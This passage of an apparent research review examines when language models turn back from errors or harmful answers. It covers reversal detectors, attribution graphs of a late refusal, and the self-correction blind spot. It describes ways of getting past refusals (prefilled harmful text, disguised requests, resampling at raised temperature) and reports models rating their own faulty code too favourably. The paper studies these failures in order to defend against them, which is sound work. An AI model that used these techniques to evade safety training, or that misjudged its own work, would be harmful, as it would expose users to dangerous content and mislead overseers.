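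In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) used only errors that the models had made themselves. Four models attempted each mathematics problem eight times, and Theron kept the problems that a model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, since the model could solve them. Claude Opus 5.5 then found the first faulty step, and the tested model continued from there. The method depends on Claude finding the right step. On 100 faulty solutions from an existing benchmark, Claude found the exact step in 85 and came within one step in 94.

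Theron also tested correct solutions, to see what unnecessary doubt costs. After each step the models had to state their confidence, and Theron could replace the stated figure with 10% or 95%. With an instruction to re-examine the work whenever confidence was low, the 10% figure raised Llama 3.1 8B's success after a faulty step by 15.9 percentage points compared with the 95% figure. After a correct step, it lowered success by 22.8 points. An outside monitor that inserts such doubt therefore has to be right often enough for the gains to exceed the losses:

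break-even precision = loss on correct text / (gain on faulty text + loss on correct text)

For Llama this is 22.8/(15.9 + 22.8), or about 59%. A test with only faulty text would have shown the gain but not the loss.

### How to recognise a reversal

The simplest way to detect a reversal is to search for certain words and phrases. *The Value Axis* (2026) marks a mathematics solution as backtracking if it contains any of 13 phrases, including "Wait", "Actually", and "No" followed by a comma and a space. A single match marks the whole solution, which can be thousands of tokens long. The list would catch "Sydney, no, Canberra", but if the program matches plain strings, it would also catch "waiter", and "casino" before a comma.

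Theron's detector searches for patterns such as "wait", "mistake", "recalculat" and "let me re". In a manual check of 100 matches, 94 were genuine corrections or recalculations, a precision of 94%. Most of the false matches were phrases such as "let me rewrite". Theron didn't measure recall, the share of all reversals that the detector finds. The detector would miss "Sydney, no, Canberra", for example, because "no" isn't among its patterns.

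Theron's results suggest that a detector like this misses many recoveries. When Qwen2.5-7B simply continued from its own errors, it reached the right answer 21.4% of the time, but the detector flagged only 1.4% of continuations. Even if every flagged continuation ended correctly, the model recovered without using any of the listed words in at least 20% of continuations. The detector can also flag continuations that end in a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B, given the 10% figure and the instruction to re-examine, produced the listed words in 92.3% of continuations but the right answer in only 32.5%.

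Word lists do still worse when the same words have other uses. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) studies a figure of speech in which writers correct themselves for effect, and compares a keyword detector with human labels on 206 Italian passages. The detector's precision was 0.45 and its recall 0.52. Precision was 0.82 on the model-written passages, though there were only 26 of them, and 0.17 on human writing, because people mostly used the same words for plain contrast. The two annotators didn't agree closely either, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *Self-Correction Bench* includes "but" and "however" in its list of correction markers, although writers usually use both words without retracting the earlier claim.

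A model acting as judge can take the meaning into account. Yang and Jia's judge agreed with human labels on 39 of 40 examples from one question set and 38 of 40 from the other. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), the judge decides whether the model maintained its claim, retracted it without a replacement, or corrected it. Under the judge's instructions, adding detail to a claim counts as maintaining it, so "Sydney, a harbour city of five million people" would be classed as maintained.

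Judges do less well when nothing in the text announces the change. McKenzie and colleagues told their main judge to count a new attempt only where the model explicitly said it was starting over. When they compared five judge models on 1,000 responses, any two agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt. They also tried a broader judge, which rated from 0 to 10 how far a response had drifted back to the topic, whether or not the model announced it. A person then rated 40 of the responses without seeing the judge's scores. The responses the judge rated highest averaged 8.2 from the judge and 3.3 from the person. Some of these had never left the topic, some were in another language, and some stayed mildly off topic throughout. McKenzie and colleagues therefore used only explicit restarts for their quantitative claims.

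Published counts mostly cover announced reversals, because judges can agree on where a reversal begins when the model writes "Wait". Unannounced reversals have no such marker. To count "The capital of Australia is Sydney's smaller rival, Canberra" as a reversal, a researcher would need evidence that the model was going to name Sydney as the capital when it wrote "Sydney".

### Where in the sentence the turn falls

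None of these studies reports how often a model reverses course before finishing the faulty sentence. In several of them, the text stops after that sentence has already ended.

| Study | Where the model takes over | What the study records |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Jia | Right after the answer, with no full stop | Whether the model retracts |
| *Self-Correction Bench* | After the error; in its main example, after a full stop | Whether the final answer is right |
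| Theron | After the faulty step and its confidence figures | Final answer, and any listed words |
| Jeon and colleagues | At ten equally spaced tokens | Whether the final answer is right |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Between sentences of the reasoning | Whether the final answer complies |
| McKenzie and colleagues | Nowhere; the model writes the whole response | The text and score of each attempt |

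The closest record of where a reversal begins comes from a study with a different purpose. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) built a program that recognises refusals by their opening words, so it misses answers that open by complying and then decline. To find out how often this happened, they had two Claude models annotate 766 refusals from seven open-weight models, all of which the program had missed at least once. The annotators classified the first clause of each response as refusing, complying, pushing back or deflecting. They also copied out the words where the first explicit refusal began, starting at the refusing clause even if it came mid-sentence. For example, in "I can help with creative writing, but I cannot write fake reviews", the opening complies and the refusal starts at "but".

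Only 31 of the models' 8,512 refusals (0.36%) opened by complying and then explicitly declined. The refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the answer, and in 29 of the 31 cases the model had not yet provided anything the user asked for. Howard and colleagues don't report how many of these refusals fell in the same sentence as the offer to help. Some evidently did not, since in one pattern common in Google's Gemma models, the model offers help within safety guidelines in one sentence and declines in the next. The annotators copied the exact words, so anyone with the annotations could check each case for a full stop between the offer and the refusal.

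The 0.36% is a share of refusals, so it doesn't measure how often a model that has begun to comply turns back. Measuring that would require counting all the compliant openings to harmful requests, including those the model followed through on. It's also doubtful that "I can help with creative writing, but" marks a change of course. It may be a polite formula for refusing, like the concessions that writers plan from the start. Resampling continuations from "I can help with creative writing" could settle this. If nearly all of them refuse, the opening was part of the refusal, but if most comply, the model that wrote "but I cannot" did turn back.

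A proper measure would record the token where the sentence went wrong, the token where the reversal began and the next sentence boundary, as Levelt did with the equivalent points in speech. The 25 retractions in the first example might then divide into 4 before the full stop and 21 after it. Recall would still be 0.25, but the mid-sentence rate would be 0.04. The test would need faulty sentences that the model wrote itself, on matters it has been shown to know, cut off before the full stop. It would also need correct sentences, to count how many times the model abandons a true statement.

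To find reversals, researchers would have to resample the continuation after every token. Suppose most continuations of "The capital of Australia is Sydney" leave Sydney as the answer, while most continuations of "The capital of Australia is Sydney's smaller rival" end with Canberra. The reversal then occurs between those two points, whether or not a word marks it. At 16 continuations per token, a 30-token sentence would require 480 continuations, and people would still need to check a sample of the labels recording which answer each one gives.

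## The view that a sentence, once begun, carries the model to its end

According to the first of the three views, the words a model has already written make one kind of continuation so likely that the model seldom changes course before it reaches a grammatical stopping point. The best evidence is a single response from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When a user made a dangerous request directly, the model refused. When the user disguised the request, the model began to answer, completed a sentence of harmful content and only then refused, opening the next sentence with "However". This is a next-sentence correction, and it leaves open why the model didn't turn back sooner.

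### How the exits closed

To find out what the model was computing at each word, Lindsey and colleagues built a substitute that replaces its neurons with 30 million features, because single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things and are hard to interpret. For a given next token, they traced which features raised its score and which earlier features had activated those. The resulting diagram, called an attribution graph, is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or boosting the same features in the original and checking whether the text changed as predicted.

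The graphs suggest that the model started to answer because it had recognized the dangerous subject but not that the user wanted instructions. Two features linked to harmful requests or refusals were active early on, but at only about 30% and 10% of their peak under the direct request. When the researchers activated a feature for the specific dangerous activity at that point, the model could refuse immediately. Grammar doesn't explain this initial failure to recognize the request.

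The model then restated the request in its own plain words, and the features for the dangerous activity rose to roughly 80% of their level under the direct request. From then on, the model had the information it needed to refuse, so the rest of the sentence is a fair test of whether it could act on it before the full stop.

Right after the restatement, the model had about a 5% chance of writing "I" and going on to refuse. A few words later, the sentence reached a verb that needed an object. The most likely next token, at 56%, named something specific, and the model wrote it in the answer under study. But in about 30% of continuations from the same point, the model changed course mid-sentence, naming only a vague category and adding a clause such as "which I cannot and will not provide specific instructions about".

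Lindsey and colleagues examined each plausible alternative token at each position after the model had named something specific. They found that the model was very likely to continue with harmful content until a comma ended the clause or a full stop ended the sentence. They attribute this to the model's tendency to stay consistent with itself and to follow English grammar.

These figures support the commitment view less clearly than they first appear to. The chance of turning back didn't shrink steadily as the sentence grew, since it rose from about 5% at the comma ending the restatement to 30% at the verb. Nor did it follow the punctuation, since the verb was in the middle of a clause. The chance seems to have been higher at the verb because the object was still open, so a vague noun could lead smoothly into a refusal.

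Grammar doesn't fully explain the last stretch either. English allows a writer to name something specific and then add "which I shouldn't be telling you", and a writer can always break off. Such sentences are rare in published prose because authors usually remove their false starts. Training data made up largely of such prose would contain far fewer break-offs than Levelt's recordings, which would make breaking off improbable for a model even though the grammar permits it. This is a guess about training data, but it would explain why the model's exits depended on finding a smooth way out.

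Anthropic's research summary for a general audience overstates the finding in stating that the model "only managed to pivot to refusal after completing a grammatically coherent sentence". This is true of the one answer it prints, but on the same prompt, nearly a third of continuations from the verb reversed course before the sentence ended.

### What the full stop did

At the end of the harmful sentence, two groups of features combined to promote "However". One group represented harmful requests, and the model's own restatement had activated it. The other, which the researchers call "new sentence" features, becomes active at full stops. Refusal features worked against "However" and promoted "I", the usual first word of this model's refusals. Either word could begin a refusal, but only "However" would mark the contrast with the previous sentence.

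To see what the "new sentence" features contributed, Lindsey and colleagues set them to zero and let the model continue. They did this twice and treated attention, which lets the model draw on earlier words, differently each time.

| "New sentence" features | Attention | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Active | As normal | Refused, opening with "However" |
| Set to zero | Frozen at its original pattern | Mostly dropped "However" and refused directly |
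| Set to zero | Free to change | Went on complying |

With attention frozen, the features could affect the next word only through routes the model had already set up. Removing the features then changed the wording of the refusal, but the model still refused. With attention free to change, removing them also changed which earlier words the model drew on, and the model no longer refused. So the start of a new sentence seems to have mattered mainly because it redirected the model's attention. It may have led the model to draw again on the evidence of harm in the earlier text, but the graphs can't confirm this because they treat the attention pattern as fixed and don't show how it arose. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the key mechanism is missing from the graphs.

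A method for filling this gap came out four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how strongly one position draws on another. They split the score into contributions from pairs of features:

attention score = Σᵢ Σⱼ (contribution of feature i at the current position paired with feature j at the earlier one) + remaining terms

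A large contribution shows which combination of concepts made the model draw on that earlier word. In one test, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku either whether a banana is yellow or whether it is red. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, responded when the colour matched the fruit, and others responded when it did not. The researchers changed the model's answer from "Yes" to "No" by weakening the "yellow" feature and adding the "red" feature at the input to these heads.

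If similar heads operate on a model's own sentences, they could detect the conflict between "capital of Australia" and "Sydney" as soon as the model has written "Sydney". But the statement about the banana was in a user's question, and the model only had to judge it. Kamath and colleagues don't return to the refusal case, so their examples don't explain why the "new sentence" features changed the model's attention there.

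### How far one prompt can go

Lindsey and colleagues call all their examples existence proofs, and this case study covers only one prompt and one model. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases where it had worked. The substitute model is also an imperfect copy of the original. The exit percentages are more reliable in this respect because they come from the original model's probabilities.

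The result also depended on the prompt's wording. The model had about a 5% probability of refusing right after the restatement with the original prompt, but a high probability with slight variations of it. The model's tendency to continue the sentence therefore competed with a tendency to refuse, and a small change in wording could determine which prevailed. This means that starting a sentence does not always create a fixed barrier to changing course.

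The pull towards finishing a sentence can also affect refusals. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a harmless question on a dangerous subject that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused to answer. The model began with "I do not provide" and went on to decline to give advice on making something dangerous, which the user hadn't asked for. The researchers interpret this as the same pressure, here working towards refusal. Because the sentence began as a refusal, it had to name something the model would refuse to do.

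Two interventions fit this interpretation. When the researchers suppressed the features for refusing, the model completed the sentence with an accurate description of the user's harmless topic. When they suppressed the features for the dangerous subject, the model named a different, unrelated activity that it normally refuses to help with. The researchers ask readers to treat the note's results like preliminary findings shared by a colleague at a lab meeting, and the results again concern a single prompt. They are still useful evidence, because the sentence went wrong when the model kept refusing, so its caution can't have been missing.

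### Safety training and the first few words

An earlier paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), gives a different reason why models seldom turn back. It argues that safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. On a test of 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a comparable Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

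These openings strongly affect the rest of an answer, even in models without safety training. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had been trained to predict text but not to refuse requests, and started their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, someone who begins to decline usually goes on to decline, and the models had apparently learned this pattern from that text alone. This result is stronger evidence that an opening shapes what follows than either of the Anthropic cases, because it covers hundreds of requests and two models.

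It also means that developers can make a model look safe by changing only its first few words. To check whether existing training had done this, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained model with its base version at every position in a set of harmful answers. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the trained model's probability for a token and q is the base model's:

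divergence = Σ p × ln(p/q), summed over all tokens

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, "I" and "Sure". If the trained model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 1.76. If the trained model gives them 50% and 50% and the base model gives them 45% and 55%, it is only 0.005. In the actual comparison, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model predicted its next words much as the base model did. As a result, when the researchers prefilled longer and longer stretches of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose quickly from near zero to more than half.

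The paper gives two reasons for this pattern. Much safety training uses example answers written by people, who don't naturally start to help with something harmful and then refuse. Later training rewards or penalises the model's own answers, but a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a bad start to learn from. If it does so once in 1,000 harmful requests, 100,000 training answers contain only about 100 chances to practise turning back. The paper proposes training on answers that begin harmfully and then refuse.

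Developers' models have changed since 2024, but the diagnosis is still used. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites it as a weakness of direct preference optimisation, a widely used training method that teaches a model to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones. Stock openings are still in use too. On one benchmark, Howard and colleagues found that 87 of Qwen2.5-7B's 91 refusals of harmful requests began "I'm sorry, but I" when the model always took its top-scoring token.

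The same study suggests that the refusals don't depend on those openings alone. The researchers raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 2.0, which makes unlikely words more common, and the share of Qwen's refusals with a stock opening fell from 75.8% to 51.1%. Yet coherent answers that didn't refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2% of samples, and the model mostly refused in other words. Repeated attempts did get past some refusals, though. Across the study's seven models, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the requests that a model had originally refused got at least one coherent answer without a refusal in ten tries at the higher temperature.

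Shallow safety training and commitment to a sentence are separate explanations, although they often predict the same output. Shallow safety training would make a model less likely to refuse the further it gets into its answer, while commitment to a sentence would make it less likely to refuse only until the sentence ends. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer favours the second explanation, because the model refused after a whole sentence of compliance, well past the first few tokens. Distance from the start can't fully explain other models' behaviour either, since *Any-Depth Alignment* shows that inserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn restores refusals deep inside harmful answers.

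Later evidence on sentence boundaries is indirect. Howard and colleagues sampled 310 new answers, at the higher temperature, to the 31 requests that had drawn a compliant opening and then a refusal. Of these answers, 104 were coherent and didn't refuse. The models could therefore go either way on these requests, and a late refusal may reflect a close call more than the release of grammatical pressure. The reasoning experiments by Yamaguchi and colleagues show that a single opening sentence can settle whether a model refuses, which fits the idea of commitment, but they also show that the commitment can continue after the sentence ends.

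A direct test would keep the words the same and change only whether the sentence has ended. Researchers could let a model continue many times from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" followed by a comma, and many times from the same words followed by a full stop. If it corrected itself in 2% of the continuations after the comma and 20% of those after the full stop, ending the sentence would make correction more likely. If the two rates were equal, the model would be committed to its claim whether or not the sentence had ended.

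### Errors that outlast the sentence

In 2023, researchers described a form of commitment to factual mistakes that they called snowballing hallucinations. A snowballing model makes a false statement and then adds further falsehoods that agree with it, including some that it could recognise as false if a user asked about them separately. After writing "The capital of Australia is Sydney", for example, it might place Parliament House beside the harbour. Each added sentence can be complete and grammatical, so the model can continue the error across several sentences. A tendency to stay consistent with earlier claims can explain this, but pressure to finish a sentence can't.

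*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model working out who the British head of state is. If the model wrongly writes "The current year is 2021", it will probably go on to name Queen Elizabeth, who was head of state that year but died in 2022. By the time it reaches the name, it is nearly certain of its choice, so its confidence at that point doesn't show that the outcome was open a few words earlier.

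"Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation" examined answers by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to find where their outcomes became fixed. At every token, the study substituted each reasonably likely alternative, had the model finish the answer several times, and recorded the final answers. In one case the correct answer was the actress Robin Tunney, and she was the most common outcome through the first part of the response. At token 34, the most common outcome abruptly switched to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Many responses had such forking points, some of them at punctuation marks and other tokens with no obvious bearing on the question. This suggests that a single token can fix a model's answer well before the sentence ends.

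Some of the apparent volatility in such curves comes from small samples. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, taking up to 1,000 continuations for each candidate token. With that many samples, the probabilities of the final answers stayed level or drifted slowly over long stretches, and changed sharply only at a few forking points.

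They also measured how easily a coarser search misses a fork. They compared each estimated spread of answers with the reference, using a distance from 0 for an exact match to 1 for no answers in common. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, the average distance near forks was 0.067. At every sixteenth token it was 0.159, and wider gaps made little further difference because the search had already effectively missed the fork. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut only at sentence ends, which is often coarser still, since sentences are often longer than sixteen tokens.

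### The compounding-error argument

A more general argument concludes that any system that writes one token at a time must eventually go astray. Suppose each token carries a chance e of taking the text off course, and nothing ever brings it back. Then the chance that a text of n tokens stays on course throughout is

survival = (1 − e)ⁿ

Even with an error rate of only e = 0.001 per token, the probability of producing n = 1,000 tokens without an error is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At 5,000 tokens, it is below 0.01.

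The arithmetic is right, so any objection must concern the assumptions. Reasoning models can write 10,000 or more tokens of working and still reach correct answers. To do that 90% of the time without recovering from errors, a model would need an e of at most about one in 95,000. That is conceivable if most tokens carry no risk, as the long level stretches in *Forking Fast* suggest. The other possibility is that models do recover from errors, as their working often shows.

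Recovery changes the result a great deal. Suppose that a text which has gone off course returns with probability r at each token, and write pₜ for the chance that it is on course after t tokens. It can be on course at the next token either because it was already there and stayed, or because it was off course and returned:

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − e) + (1 − pₜ)r

In the long run the two movements balance. Setting pₜ₊₁ equal to pₜ gives

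long-run share on course = r / (e + r)

With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, the share is 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91. It no longer depends on the length of the text. The full solution, for a text that starts on course, is

pₙ = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is 0, this formula reduces to the original survival formula. If r is 0.01, its value settles at 0.91 well before the thousandth token. So even a model that takes 100 tokens on average to return from an error avoids the collapse that the original argument predicts.

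This reply assumes that r stays the same however long the text has been off course, but snowballing gives a reason to doubt that. If each false statement makes the next one more likely, r falls over time, much as readers of garden-path sentences found recovery harder the longer they had held the wrong analysis. In the extreme case, r drops to zero after a few sentences, and from then on the text cannot recover, as in the original argument.

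The two formulas also apply to different tasks. The solution to a mathematics problem only has to be on course when it reaches the answer, so r/(e + r) is the relevant quantity. With a dangerous request, any harmful token is a failure, and the chance of producing none is still (1 − e)ⁿ, whatever the value of r.

On the commitment view, r also varies from token to token. For example, a model might write sentences of 25 tokens, never turn back inside one, and return to course at 22% of the sentence ends it reaches while off course. Over a long text, about 91% of its tokens are on course, the same share as for the model that could turn back anywhere with r = 0.01. But if the first model goes wrong at the fifth token of a sentence, it must write another 20 before it can turn back, while the second has a small chance of turning back at the next token.

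## The view that models can turn back but are rarely moved to

Models often fail to correct themselves even after a sentence is over, which suggests that pressure to finish the sentence isn't the main thing stopping them. In one test, the model's turn already contained a wrong answer to 1 + 1, the complete sentence "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn there. When the same sentence was in the user's message, the model replied that the answer is 2, so it could do the sum.

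On the second view, models can turn back but usually lack a trigger to do so. There are two rival accounts of what is missing. According to one, a model doesn't check text in its own turn as it would check text in a user's. According to the other, the model's internal states represent the wrong answer as correct while it is writing, so nothing prompts a retraction.

### The same error in two places

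Ken Tsui, an independent researcher, built *Self-Correction Bench* to test the first account. It contains three sets of errors:

- 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as "What letter comes after A?" answered with C
- 1,313 school mathematics problems with worked solutions, each with one reasoning error that GPT-4.1 had inserted
- 448 harder mathematics problems with faulty solutions that language models had written without any prompting to make mistakes

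Tsui gave these to 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering. The table shows how often they reached the right answer when the error was in the user's turn and when it was in their own, along with results for two Claude models.

| Error set | 14 open models, user's turn → own turn | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% → 49.9% | 82.2% → 69.2% | 99.7% → 42.7% |
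| School mathematics | 88.1% → 18.3% | 88.4% → 32.8% | 97.4% → 65.5% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% → 20.0% | 38.2% → 8.0% | 87.7% → 57.6% |

The blind spot averaged 64.5% across the 14 models, meaning that a model's success rate fell by nearly two thirds on average when an error appeared in its own turn instead of the user's. The blind spot was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

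Models vary widely around these averages. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own turn, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning switched off, corrected 0.4%. Both models write one token at a time, so this evidently doesn't prevent such corrections. Sonnet 4's gap was widest on the easiest questions, which it could clearly answer. Perhaps it stops there because "The answer is C." resembles a finished reply. But Haiku's gap was narrowest on the same questions, so this can't fully explain the results.

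Tsui traces the gap to training data. In five widely used collections of example answers, the median example contains no correction markers, while in a collection written by reasoning models it contains 170. Some of this difference is due to length, because reasoning runs much longer than an ordinary answer. Still, the low counts are consistent with the suspicion that models learn mostly from prose whose writers have removed their false starts. Fine-tuning on examples with corrections also narrowed the gap.

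### Changing the role inside the model

Tsui then looked for what differs inside the model between the two conditions. For each error, Tsui recorded the internal state at the error's last token, once in the model's turn and once in the user's, and averaged the differences:

role direction = average of (state in the model's turn − state in the user's turn)

With the error back in the model's own turn, Tsui left the text unchanged and subtracted a multiple of this "conversational-role direction" from the state at that one token, in one layer of the network. If the direction represents whose turn the error is in, subtracting it should make the model treat its own error more like a user's.

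Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school mathematics problems from 1.9% to 25.8% at a strength of 3 and to 31.4% at a strength of 5. Accuracy was 65.2% when the error was actually in the user's turn, so steering at a strength of 5 closed a little under half of the gap. Steering with a random direction of the same size barely changed accuracy, and steering the opposite way cut it to almost zero. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 19.0% to 60.8% at a strength of 5, compared with 89.5% when the error was in the user's turn.

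The direction was derived only from the school mathematics problems, but it also raised Llama's accuracy on the trivial questions from 13.6% to 48.6%, so it seems to represent something more general than a type of mathematical error. It did no better than the controls for Qwen on the trivial questions, perhaps because Qwen already corrected most of those errors.

At the highest strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant turn before it corrected the error. Tsui writes that it was as if the model's own output "had become a user message to respond to". But the marker also suggests that the direction signals that a turn has just ended and a new one is due, which is different from signaling who wrote the text.

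The benchmark also contains only errors, so it can't show whether a steered model would reject correct answers just as readily. Role can't be the only trigger either, because appending "Wait" got models to correct errors again while barely moving their internal states along this direction.

### Inserted errors and the model's own

A sceptic can object that a failure to correct inserted errors may say little about the mistakes a model makes itself.

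Tsui replies with a lower bound from small models, which caught 4.3% to 10.8% of their own errors when these were presented as the user's. Llama 3.1 8B caught 4.3% of its mathematical errors and 10.8% of its factual ones. The models probably lacked the knowledge to catch some of the errors they missed, because the share caught on one benchmark rose to between 10.5% and 12.5% when Tsui left out the two hardest sets of competition problems.

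Even this lower bound is uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B caught 5.3% of 76 factual errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 10.4%. Some successes may also come from answering the question afresh, without detecting the error. The result supports the claim that models leave some of their correctable errors uncorrected but, as Tsui says, the 64.5% figure doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use.

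Models probably find their own errors harder to catch than inserted ones, wherever the errors occur. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B trivia questions and then asked it whether its answers were right. It endorsed 68% of its wrong answers. It told right from wrong more reliably when they substituted wrong answers it hadn't given, even plausible ones. This fits the idea that a model's own wrong answer is usually the one it finds most plausible. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger model did. It suggests that stronger models make fewer shallow mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found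 that correction skills learned on inserted errors carried over poorly to a model's own errors.

A model may be able to detect that an inserted error isn't its own. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, researchers prefilled a model's answer with an out-of-place word, "bread". In the next turn, the model disowned the word as an accident. When the researchers also added a representation of "bread" to the model's earlier internal states, the model accepted the word as intended. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed this effect most clearly. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues point out in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that such an ability could undermine safety tests that rely on prefills.

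If a model treats an inserted error as someone else's text, it should be more likely to correct it, so its blind spot for errors in its own text would be larger than the benchmark suggests.

### Whose turn it is, and whether the turn is new

In Tsui's comparison, the speaker's role and the start of a new turn change together. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Ten models rated actions, such as code changes, that appeared either in a user's message or in the assistant's previous turn. In both cases, the model gave its rating in a new turn.

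The models still judged actions in their own previous turn more favourably. In one comparison, Khullar and colleagues measured how well a model's ratings separated its working code from its faulty code, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.99 when the code appeared in a user's message, 0.92 when it was in the model's previous turn and 0.89 when the model rated the code in the same turn it wrote it. Most of the drop came from inflated ratings of faulty code. Longer hidden reasoning didn't consistently help.

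So a model's ratings depend on whose turn the text is in, even when the model starts a new turn. But the bias was much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had written the text, and none of Tsui's errors were written by the model being tested. If Khullar and colleagues' finding applies to correcting text as well as rating it, whose turn the error is in shouldn't by itself produce a gap as large as 64.5% for inserted errors, and much of that gap may come from having to continue an existing turn.

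Telling a model outright who wrote the text had little effect in their experiments. But in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), all ten models gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as someone else's.

Models don't always correct an error placed in the user's turn either. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports that models challenge false statements less when the user is looking for information than when the user asks them to verify something, and less when the user attributes the claim to a textbook rather than a friend. Tsui's user message is a question followed by a wrong answer, which comes close to asking for a check, so the implied request may explain some of the high accuracy in that condition.

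*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) proposes instead that the blind spot depends on how an error spreads through attention from one step to the next. To replace the role account, this explanation would have to show why the same words are less harmful in a user's message.

### Opening a new turn in the middle of an answer

*Any-Depth Alignment*, a paper mainly about defence, provides evidence from harmful answers. It first confirms that refusal rates collapse as the harmful text already in place gets longer. Claude Sonnet 4 kept refusing for longer than most models, but with 100 tokens in place it refused less than a quarter of the time.

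The defence uses the role header, a short marker for the start of an assistant turn. At regular intervals, a program copies the text so far, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If the model refuses, the program shows the user the refusal and stops the original answer. Otherwise, the program discards the copy and the original answer continues.

Adding a few tokens of formatting after 500 tokens of a harmful answer raised Sonnet 4's refusal rate to over 95%. Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from at most 1.3% to between 79% and 94%, depending on the set of requests. These models could therefore still refuse deep inside a harmful answer.

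However, the header leaves the harmful text attributed to the assistant and only places the model at the start of another turn, where safety training has taught it to refuse. The result is therefore better evidence that a new turn matters than that authorship does.

The program checks at fixed token counts, so a check can fall in the middle of a sentence. A refusal there shows that the model doesn't need to finish the sentence first, which counts against a strict version of the commitment view. But the header also frees the model from continuing that sentence, so an outside program has made possible what looks to the reader like a break-off.

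The researchers also trained probes on the models' internal states at the inserted header. These probes separated harmful from harmless text with more than 99.5% accuracy across several model families, while probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did worse. The researchers conclude that models have an innate sense of harm, which the header brings out. A more cautious reading is that the harm is already plain in the text by then, and the model gathers evidence about the whole conversation at the header.

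In a less well aligned model derived from DeepSeek-R1, inserting the header restored fewer refusals, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. Information that a simple classifier can read may therefore have little influence on what the model writes. As a defence, the probe doesn't depend on the model refusing, and it raised a false alarm for Gemma on only 0.4% of harmless questions with alarming wording. However, it needs access to internal states, and with either version some harmful text may reach the user before the next check.

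### When a wrong answer registers as right

Yang and Jia offer the other account, based on the models' own wrong answers that they could recognise as wrong. The models had to name a person with a given profession and birthplace in one set of questions, and a child of a given parent in the other.

Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters seldom retracted their wrong answers. The highest rate was 25.8%, for Llama 3.1 8B on the birthplace questions, and the lowest was 1.5%, for Olmo 2 7B on the parent questions. Between 77% and 99% of the answers they did retract were wrong.

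Size appears to help, as the much larger Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers on the birthplace questions, at 91% precision. Wording also matters. The share of its wrong answers that Llama 8B retracted rose to 46.1% when the question began "Can you name" and fell to 5.8% when it ended "Just name one." Asking for a single name presumably makes the model less likely to add anything, including a retraction.

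Yang and Jia tested whether the models internally represented their wrong answers as right, or represented them as wrong without this affecting the text. They trained probes on 2,400 answers, half of them wrong, to general-knowledge questions, then applied the probes to the models' internal state just after each of the models' own answers.

The probes were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones but much better at predicting retraction, and models tended to take back answers with low scores. Uncertainty didn't explain this. Three measures of it, including how much a model's answers varied when it answered the same question five times, predicted retraction barely better than chance. Yang and Jia therefore interpret the probe's score as the model's momentary belief, and conclude that models don't retract wrong answers because they believe them at the time.

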